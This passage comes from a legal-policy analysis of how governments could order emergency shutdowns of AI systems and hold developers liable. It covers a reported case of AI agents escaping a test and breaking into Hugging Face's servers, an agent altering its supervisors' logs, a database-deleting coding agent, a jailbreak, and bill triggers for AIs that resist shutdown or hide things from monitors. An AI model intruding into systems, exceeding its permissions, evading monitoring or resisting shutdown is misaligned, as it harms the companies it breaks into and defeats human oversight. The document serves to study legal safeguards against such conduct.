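- the risk of a mistake, and how far a better procedure would reduce it;
- the government's interests, including the need for speed.

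Courts have long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let health inspectors destroy spoiled poultry without one because the owner could sue afterwards. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to an AI shutdown. The Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt a strip mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public. The mine's operator could request temporary relief and get a decision within five days.

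A shutdown order that follows the *Hodel* pattern should survive a court challenge if the danger is immediate, but officials cannot just assert urgency. In August the D.C. Circuit (2026) ruled for Hesai, which the Defense Department had listed as a Chinese military company. The court held that the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified material behind the decision and let it respond before making the listing final. Lin applied the same principle to Anthropic because the government had shown no urgency.

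Her ruling also shows why even a short conversation is useful. Anthropic could not reach a model once the department had installed it, but officials feared that the company could disable its models during a military operation. Lin concluded that the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding. Officials dealing with a runaway agent could be just as wrong about which machines the developer controls.

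The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving in September, holding that the skipped procedures would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due-process precedents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The objection is a good one because a hearing is supposed to test the government's reasons, and an official who has already announced a decision can nearly always claim that nothing would have changed it.

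A 90-minute deadline, like the one Anthropic reportedly had in June, could be fair if a model were attacking a power grid. Keeping the order in force for 18 days without giving the company a formal chance to contest it would be much harder to justify.

### Compensation for a taking

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". A claim on this ground rarely stops an order, because courts generally won't block a taking if the company can sue for money later.

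The company is unlikely to win compensation for a short pause. Courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The government could also argue that nobody has a property right to run an AI system that breaks into other people's computers.

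A company's claim for compensation is stronger if the government itself uses the company's property. The government took control of the country's coal mines during a strike in 1943, and the Supreme Court later made it pay one company's operating losses. A developer could rely on that case if officials took over its chips to run other work.

The government may not owe compensation for property it destroys in an emergency. Under an old rule, it owes nothing if it pulls down a house to stop a fire from spreading. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), after the US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila so that advancing Japanese forces could not use them. It is unclear how far the rule extends today. In 2024 the Court declined to hear the case of a Texas woman whose house police had wrecked while pursuing a fugitive, and two justices wrote that the question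 was important and unresolved.

Deleting an escaped copy of a model would fit the emergency rule well, and the developer would lose little if it still had the original. Deleting the only copy of the weights after engineers had isolated the model would be much harder to defend, because the emergency would be over and the model might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Customers have a weaker claim to compensation than the developer. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's output and owed nothing to a buyer whose contract the company could no longer fulfil. A company in Legion's position would face the same problem.

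### Restricting or punishing speech

A company might claim that running a model is a form of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is expressive. But the government can regulate what code does if it has a substantial reason unrelated to the ideas the code expresses.

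That makes the argument very weak for an internal agent that is entering other companies' servers. It is stronger for a chatbot that millions of people use to read and write, especially if officials object to its opinions. An order to switch off the agent's tools but let the model answer questions would be easier to defend than a complete shutdown.

Retaliation is a separate claim that can defeat an otherwise lawful order. Under the test Lin applied, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government must then prove it would have done the same thing without the speech.

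Hegseth's words helped Anthropic. His post accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" the day after its chief executive publicly refused the department's terms. A few days later, a senior defence official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if the department suspected the company of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. In its April order, the court had also found that Anthropic had not shown "that its speech has been chilled" during the case, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism were hard to separate. But Lin's account better explains the ban on unrelated business, because refusing a contract term is a reason to find another supplier and does not explain a boycott.

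The same issue could arise over the June export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he was right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Neither fact proves retaliation, since Lutnick signed the order and cited a specific flaw.

A documented emergency is the government's best defence. Lin distinguished a Ninth Circuit case in which stray hostile remarks did not defeat an order that had a genuine security basis. Officials should therefore document the danger before they act, treat similar systems alike and avoid posting opinions about the company on social media.

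### Secret orders and the argument for speed

The Cato Institute warns that any president could withdraw a model "on a whim" without publishing reasons or meeting a fixed standard. It mainly fears that an administration would cite a security risk to punish a company whose model it considered biased or "too woke". It adds that a company cannot ask a court to examine reasons the company has never seen.

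The last point is overstated. Anthropic sued before it had seen the full file behind its designation, and the government then had to produce the file in court. But Anthropic could rely on ordinary administrative review in San Francisco. A company suing under export-control law might have much less information to support its case, so Cato's concern is most serious there.

The government has good reason to issue an emergency order before a hearing, because an agent may copy itself while lawyers argue about procedure. It also has good reason to keep technical details secret for a while, because an early announcement could reveal an unrepaired flaw to hackers. Neither concern justifies refusing to give the company the reasons privately or issuing an order with no end date. A judge can read classified evidence in private if necessary.

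Some of the government's supporters accept that courts have a role. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the military's need for reliable suppliers, but agrees that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. That would protect companies better than lawsuits, which took more than five months to produce the first full ruling on Anthropic's designation.

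### The European tests

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them. A measure must also be proportionate: it must be able to achieve its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. To show that a measure was necessary, the Commission could have to explain why it stopped a whole model when disconnecting one agent might have been enough.

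European courts also make exceptions for urgency. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian broadcaster RT France without hearing it first. The EU's General Court upheld the ban that July because the situation was extremely urgent and the measure was temporary. But in *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice struck down an asset freeze because the EU had never told the man the evidence against him, before or after the freeze. The EU may therefore act against a company without warning, but it must then give reasons that the company can contest.

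As in the United States, suing does not suspend the measure. The company must ask the court for interim relief and show that the need is urgent.

### Challenges in the invented case

The developer has little chance of overturning the restraining order over the weekend, because it had notice before the hearing on Friday 11 December and the judge ruled after both sides had a chance to speak. It should obey the order and focus on the hearing on a longer injunction, where it can argue that California's Unfair Competition Law doesn't cover a research accident.

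A short pause does not entitle the developer to compensation, and the order does not concern its opinions. If the attorney general asked the judge to order the weights deleted, the developer could argue that an encrypted copy on an isolated machine endangers nobody.

If the Commerce Department also sends a letter forbidding the developer to move the weights abroad, the developer could ask what evidence links the agent to a foreign military, but it could not bring an ordinary claim that the department's reasons were inadequate. Officials should still give the developer the unclassified evidence and a few days to respond in writing, since the restriction would remain in force during that time.

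The developer's case against the order would get stronger with time. Suppose investigators find and stop the missing process on Tuesday 15 December, but officials keep the model off until February without explaining what they still fear. The danger that justified acting quickly would be gone, and a judge would have much less reason to leave the order in place.

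## Penalties and liability

An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors and victims must look for a company or person to hold responsible. The developer is the obvious target if it ran the agent itself. If a customer ran the agent, the customer may be liable too, and so may a contractor that set up the environment from which the agent escaped.

Criminal law mostly requires intent, so an accidental escape is hard to prosecute, but civil claims often require only carelessness.

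### Federal hacking law

OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and software flaws to get into Hugging Face. If a person had done this, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. The Act's offences differ in which part of the conduct must be deliberate.

| Offence | What the defendant must have intended | Maximum prison term, first offence |
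|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information from a computer | The unauthorised access | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases, such as hacking for commercial gain |
| Damaging a computer by sending it a program or command | The damage | 10 years |
| Damaging a computer recklessly | The unauthorised access | 5 years |
| Causing damage and loss | The unauthorised access | 1 year |

The 10-year and 5-year prison terms for damage apply only if the damage has a serious result, such as losses of at least $5,000. A company convicted of a felony can be fined up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

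Several elements are easy to prove. The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including a foreign one whose use affects American commerce. The victim never gave permission, and copying a file counts as obtaining information. "Damage" is narrower. It means impairing data or a system, so an agent that only copies records can cost its victim millions without causing any.

It is harder to say who accessed the computer. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent, so victims can no longer rely on the lower court's reasoning. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court called the agent "a tool, not a person" and held that Perplexity's customers had accessed Amazon's computers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the customer's browser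 communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only supplied instructions. The court left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be accessing the computer. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, so an official should check the outcome before citing the ruling.

A developer that runs an agent for its own research has no customer to blame. If the agent is a tool, the developer was its user, but prosecutors must still show that somebody at the company intended the access.

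### Three ways to prove intent

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company may be reckless if it disables a model's safeguards and tests its hacking skills while the model is connected to the internet. That is plausible, but the offence they have in mind requires intentional access as well as recklessness about the damage.

The cases they cite have the same limit, because both defendants deliberately sent software to other people's systems. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a worm that spread across the early internet and did far more damage than he had expected. A court upheld his conviction because he had meant the worm to enter other people's computers. In the other case, Porsche sent a software update that allegedly damaged a car's system. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how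 OpenAI's experiment differs from Morris's. It differs because OpenAI told its agents to break into test software, and nobody has shown that it meant them to enter Hugging Face.

**Wilful blindness.** Alston & Bird points to *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), in which the Supreme Court allowed deliberate ignorance to count as knowledge. The defendant must believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Poor monitoring does not meet that test, though switching off an alert because it kept reporting break-ins might. Even that may not be enough for the Act's access offences, which require intent, a stricter standard than knowledge. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the main information offence in 1986.

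The best argument for liability is that managers knew an agent was inside another company's servers and let it carry on, because they can then hardly call the later access an accident. The Hugging Face record does not show this, because OpenAI had begun stopping the runs before it connected its agents to the break-in.

A company's knowledge may also be spread among its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. Courts have been more reluctant to attribute to a company an intent that no single employee had.

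Cohen and colleagues wrote on 3 August that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. The Perplexity ruling came the next day, but it concerned an agent following customers' instructions. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on a fully autonomous agent.

State prosecutors may be the first to bring charges. Arizona has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. The state had announced no charges. Arizona's computer-tampering law makes it an offence to recklessly disrupt computer services, which may be easier to prove than intentional access.

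Covering up an intrusion is much easier to prosecute than causing one by accident. Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, had not hacked anyone, but in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after hackers took data on 57 million people. An executive who hides an AI agent's break-in from investigators could face the same obstruction charge.

### Claims by the breached company

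The $5,000 loss threshold for suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is easy to meet, because the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in counts. But the victim must prove the same intent a prosecutor would, to a lower standard. The Act also bars claims for negligent software design, and a developer would argue that a suit over a badly contained agent is such a claim.

California's hacking law is broader. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" a computer. Just Security explains that "knowingly" generally means being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal. A victim does not need to show a minimum loss to sue.

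Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, is testing this law in a suit it filed against OpenAI on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

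LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, even though the January law removes a defence. Its case is also harder because it was not the company that the agents hacked. LASST also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with unlawful conduct, but LASST would have to show that it spent that time on something other than the lawsuit.

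Negligence suits the facts better. The victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable loss. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that each published incident makes the next one more foreseeable. The January law helps the victim, but the developer can still argue that its conduct did not cause the loss or that others share the blame.

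The main obstacle to a negligence claim is the economic loss rule. Under this rule, California courts generally refuse compensation when carelessness costs a stranger money but doesn't injure anyone or damage property. The victim would have to persuade a judge that corrupted data is damaged property, or that the developer owed the victim a special duty. Both arguments are difficult if the agent only copied files.

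Victims may also choose not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, for example, has said he has no plans to. The public record of what a developer did wrong may then depend on whether a government brings a case.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates individuals, not companies, and covers only products put on the market after that date.

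### Misleading claims about safety

A company can be liable for promising to contain its agents if it then fails to do so. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint's heading cites the older laws that the state is suing under, but not SB 53.

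The attorney general's choice to claim deception makes sense, because the claim can succeed by showing that what OpenAI said did not match what it did, without having to show that anyone intended a break-in. SB 53 may help in the next such case, because it requires developers to publish a safety framework, which is also a public statement that can turn out to be false.

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, before the Hugging Face attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit names the chief executive personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Florida later cited the break-ins when it asked for an order stopping OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

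The FTC, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it usually negotiates a 20-year order and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. The threat is therefore greater for a company that lets its agents escape again while under an order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

Securities law covers misleading statements to investors, including investors in private companies. Securities fraud is easier to prove than hacking because recklessness is usually enough. The penalties can still be small. In October 2024, four technology companies paid the Securities and Exchange Commission about $7 million in total for playing down how the SolarWinds hack had affected them. The Commission also sued SolarWinds over the company's claims about its security, but lost most of the case in 2024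 and dropped the rest in November 2025.

### Maximum penalties for a company with $2 billion in revenue

California, New York and Illinois set fixed sums, while European law uses a percentage of worldwide revenue.

| Law | Maximum | With $2 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | $1 million each |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million |
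| SB 315 (Illinois) | Probably the same as New York's; check the enacted text | $1 million, then $3 million, if so |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $60 million |
| GDPR, most serious violations | 4% of revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher | $80 million |
| GDPR, security and notification failures | 2% of revenue or €10 million, whichever is higher | $40 million |
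| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | No ceiling based on revenue |

SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, or departing from its own framework. It does not penalize the break-in itself. New York's original bill allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Hochul's amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

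Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for a negligent or intentional violation. It can also fine a provider that refuses to supply information or give access to a model.

Data-protection fines outside the EU can be large too. The UK's maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and China's is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. In Australia, a serious privacy violation can cost a company 30% of its revenue during the period of the violation. Each country's fines apply only to companies covered by its privacy law.

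### Whether these sums would change a developer's conduct

The highest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue earns that much in less than five hours. Renting 100,000 advanced chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $1 million in five hours. Pausing a large training run for a day could therefore cost more than the fine, so a manager who looked only at the fine would keep the run going.

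The European maximum of sixty million dollars is more serious. It equals about 11 days' revenue, which would justify hiring a large monitoring team. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a developer that doubts the AI Act covers its internal models will give the fine even less weight.

The other consequences of violating SB 53 matter more than the state penalties. A proven violation can support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, give a victim evidence of carelessness and damage the company's standing with customers. California's demands for OpenAI's profits and for changes to how it operates could cost the company far more than a few SB 53 penalties.

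Personal liability may influence managers more than fines that shareholders pay, but it may also lead them to discuss risky decisions without recording them. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce a safeguard, because a recorded risk analysis can rebut a claim of recklessness. However, the same document can show that the company knew about the danger and went ahead.

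### Contracts and insurance

Contracts determine which company finally pays. A developer can require its testing contractor to cover losses caused by a wrongly connected machine, and a deployer can require the same of its supplier. Trowers & Hamlins advises British organisations to agree on liability in advance and require prompt notice of incidents, because a deployer remains legally responsible for the risks of a system it bought. Suppliers often limit their liability to a year's fees, which may be far less than the harm. A company whose servers an agent enters, however, has no contract with anyone involved.

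Insurance can pay victims when the developer cannot afford the damages. An insurer can also demand better containment before it sells a policy, and can do so faster than a legislature. But insurers have been cautious. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Specialist cyber policies may cover a developer whose systems attack someone else's, depending on their wording.

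California does not allow insurance for deliberate harm. It also bars insurers from paying penalties that the attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law, so a developer must pay them itself.

### Liability in the invented case

Prosecutors have little chance of proving a hacking crime for the first nine days, because nobody at the developer knew what the agent was doing. Their best evidence would come from the period between Thursday morning, when the developer refused to pause its research, and Friday afternoon, when the judge ordered it to. If the missing process entered the parcel company's servers again during that time, after a written warning, prosecutors could argue that the developer had accepted the intrusion. A fine could then reach $6 million, twice the $3 million loss.

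Under SB 53, the developer owes no penalty if it reports on time, tells the truth and has followed its own framework. If it misses the deadline and has also broken its framework, it could owe up to $2 million for the two violations. New York and Illinois can't penalise conduct that ended before their laws took effect. The European Commission could seek up to $60 million under Article 101, but only if the AI Act covers the model.

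The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law depends on how the judge counts violations, and California courts have some freedom in how they do this. The maximum would be $100 million if the judge counted each of the 40,000 customers as a violation, but $22,500 if the judge counted each of the nine days. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson by counting misleading communications about its pelvic implants. The developer made no such statements to the parcel company's customers, so a penalty near $100 million is unlikely.

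The parcel company will probably sue the developer for its $3 million, claiming negligence and violations of California's hacking law. The developer will likely settle, because it would rather pay than hand over its logs in a public trial. Ireland's Data Protection Commission could fine the parcel company up to 2% of its revenue if poor security let the agent into its servers, and that fine could be larger than any the developer pays.

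## Proposed emergency shutdown powers

US regulators can close a nuclear plant, ground an aircraft or evacuate a mine before a hearing, but no American official has a comparable power over a private AI system. Several proposals from 2026 would create one. The most developed is a House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Emergency orders in other industries

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a plant's licence immediately if public health or safety requires it. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission acted because it could not rely on the people watching the reactors, although no reactor had failed. The plant stayed shut for about two years. A developer whose agent has altered its supervisors' logs has a similar problem, because it cannot fully rely on its monitoring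 of the agent.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can also act without notice. In March 2019, three days after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the agency banned American airlines from flying the aircraft and everyone else from flying it in US airspace. The order therefore applied to airlines as well as to Boeing.

When the FAA suspends an airline's or pilot's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to decide whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days.

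A federal mine inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must order everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix the problem. An imminent danger is one that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can remove it.

In most other workplaces, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot order work to stop. The inspector warns the workers and the employer, and the Labor Department can then ask a judge for an injunction. Officials dealing with a runaway AI agent also have to go to court, but unlike the Labor Department, they have no statute written for the purpose.

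| Industry | Trigger | Who decides | How long the order lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was wilful | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Until the commission lifts it | A hearing within the agency, then the courts |
| Aviation | An emergency affecting air safety | FAA | Until the FAA lifts it | For certificates, the National Transportation Safety Board; otherwise the courts |
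| Mines | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | The inspector | Until the danger has gone | An independent review commission |
| Other workplaces | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | A federal judge | At most five days if the employer had no notice | The courts |

An emergency power over AI systems needs a clear trigger, a named decision-maker, a range of measures, an end point and a quick review. It also needs officials who know the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every plant, and federal inspectors visit each underground mine at least four times a year. The government has no similar inspectors at AI laboratories, so an official deciding whether to stop a model might be learning about it for the first time.

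### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The copy published by Lieu's office (U.S. Congress, 2026) has a drafting date of 13 July, so officials should compare it with the introduced version before quoting it.

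The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company comes under the bill only if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or another system that incorporates one;
- it makes the technology available to outsiders, for example through a hosted service;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

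The bill exempts organisations that operate or supply the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, however capable the model is.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties, but the bill's text is less clear. It covers a company only if the company offers the technology to outsiders, yet it defines the technology only by its computing cost. A company that qualifies by selling one expensive model might therefore have to obey an order about another that it has never released. The company would argue that the conditions all refer to "such technology", meaning the model it sells. The government has the better argument, because the bill requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology" and does not limit this to the model it sells. A company that sells nothing would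 be outside the bill.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. CISA could use these updates to clarify whether the definitions cover unreleased models.

### When the government could order a stop

The secretary could issue an emergency order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. He would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An event qualifies if the AI system does one of the following outside structured testing:

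- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second category requires harm, so officials can act while an incident is still small. This is a big improvement on California's SB 53, under which even loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt.

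The last category, however, is very broad. The bill gives three serious examples: a system subverts its monitoring, changes its safety restrictions or gets unauthorised access to its own weights. The word "including" before these examples means that the definition is not limited to them. It could also cover the PocketOS coding agent, which arguably pursued an unintended goal when it deleted a car-rental database.

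The bill also lets the secretary order a shutdown without finding that any danger remains, whereas a mine inspector must find a danger. It requires only that an incident "has occurred", so an agent's concealment of something last month would be enough. The order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a shutdown over an old, minor lapse. Congress could make this limit firmer by requiring a finding that serious harm is continuing or likely.

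### Measures, duration and review

An order could require the company to stop the model from answering requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, or shut the model down. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check that it had, by inspecting the site if necessary.

The bill also describes gentler measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. CISA would have to consider requiring companies to build these options, but would not have to require them. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing those rules. The bill doesn't repeat that instruction for emergency orders, where it is needed most, so a hospital that depends on the model would have to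 rely on the secretary's judgment of what is proportionate.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would get no direct access to a developer's servers, so the company would still operate the switch. DW correctly objects that the scheme would depend on the cooperation of private, profit-driven companies. But a remote switch in government hands would be an attractive target for hackers, and federal officials would know less than the company's engineers about what else a shutdown might break. Australia's approach, in which government specialists take over only if directing the company would not be enough, is a better backup than a remote switch when a company is unwilling or unable to act.

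The American bill's main defect is that its orders would have no end date, whereas Australia and the UK set time limits on theirs. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and he would have five days to answer. The order would remain in force throughout, and if he did not answer, the request would count as refused.

These deadlines match those in the FAA's certificate cases, but the secretary would review his own decision, whereas a separate agency reviews the FAA's finding of an emergency. The company could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue. If it repaired the model in the third month, it would have no stated right to ask for the order to be lifted.

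The penalties are large enough to make most companies obey. After notice and a hearing, the secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, the higher fine is more than three and a half days' revenue for each day of violation. The secretary could also refer a violation to the attorney general, who could sue in federal court. This would let the Justice Department seek an injunction against a company that ignores an order, without having to prove fraud.

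The bill's reporting deadline is too long for its emergency powers to work well. A company would have 15 days to tell CISA about a covered incident, even in urgent cases, so the government might not learn of an emergency until two weeks later, when the powers would be of little use.

### Whether the bill would have reached this year's incidents

In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors claim that their bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". It's doubtful that the bill's text clearly covers either event.

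The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But "other structured testing" has no such definition, and OpenAI's test was still running while its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. CISA's power to update definitions doesn't extend to covered incidents, so it could not settle the point that way. Congress could settle it by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

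The June case fits even less well. The Fable 5 jailbreak involved no deaths or large losses, and nobody said the model had resisted a shutdown or hidden anything. Officials could stretch "loss of control" to cover a model that did what its user asked, by arguing that a model answering forbidden requests is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. If Congress wants the government to be able to withdraw a model because people might misuse it, the bill needs a separate trigger.

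### The AI Emergency Button Act and other federal bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler law. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to include a way to shut it down. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that the company, not the government, would decide when to shut a model down. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected. One objection defeats such a request, so the Senate has not voted on the bill itself.

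As Kennedy describes it, the bill provides one part of an emergency power, the technical ability to stop a system. That ability would not have helped much with the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI could already stop its test but did not see the need in time. An off switch is useful only if whoever controls it knows that something is wrong and has a reason to use it.

Other bills deal with the steps before or after a shutdown:

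- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, would have the standards agency NIST write guidelines for identifying agents, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. This could help a company that finds an unknown agent in its servers.
- Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460) has been with a House committee since May 2025. A larger package that he introduced with Lieu in April 2026 would also support whistleblowers. Neither has had a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.
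- Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject a federal law that prevented them from doing so.

### The bills' prospects in Congress

In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before 3 January 2027, when all pending bills lapse. That looks unlikely, since Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names chip exports as the AI subject the outgoing Congress may act on.

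His position improves in January, when House Democrats take control of the chamber. They elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. They may first have to decide which committee handles AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

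President Trump is the larger obstacle. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella suggests that he may have to reconsider on AI, where both parties want legislation. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry and prefers companies to police themselves.

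Lau and colleagues give Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A shutdown law is possible in 2027, but probably only if Trump accepts it or another serious incident changes many Republicans' minds.

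### California and the United Kingdom

The California Legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, two years before Congress took up the idea, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down, so the requirement would have applied even to models that were never sold. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that SB 53, the bill's successor, does not require developers to keep this ability.

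Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917, which uses a similar $100 million test. A cost threshold is easy to apply, but dangerous models can fall below it as computing prices drop. The federal bill's annual update partly addresses this problem.

California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, gives no state official a new power to order a shutdown. The Legislature would have to pass a bill to create one.

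In the United Kingdom, some MPs backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off data centres as well as AI models. Unlike the powers in either American bill, a power over data centres need not depend on who trained the model, who sells it or how much it earns. But turning off one data centre could also cut off many unrelated customers. British governments usually have the votes to defeat amendments they oppose, so this one may not reach the final law.

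### The case for clear authority

Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The June order against Anthropic supports his argument, because officials had to rely on a doubtful reading of export law. A statute would specify who can give the order and where a company can appeal, which the June letter did not.

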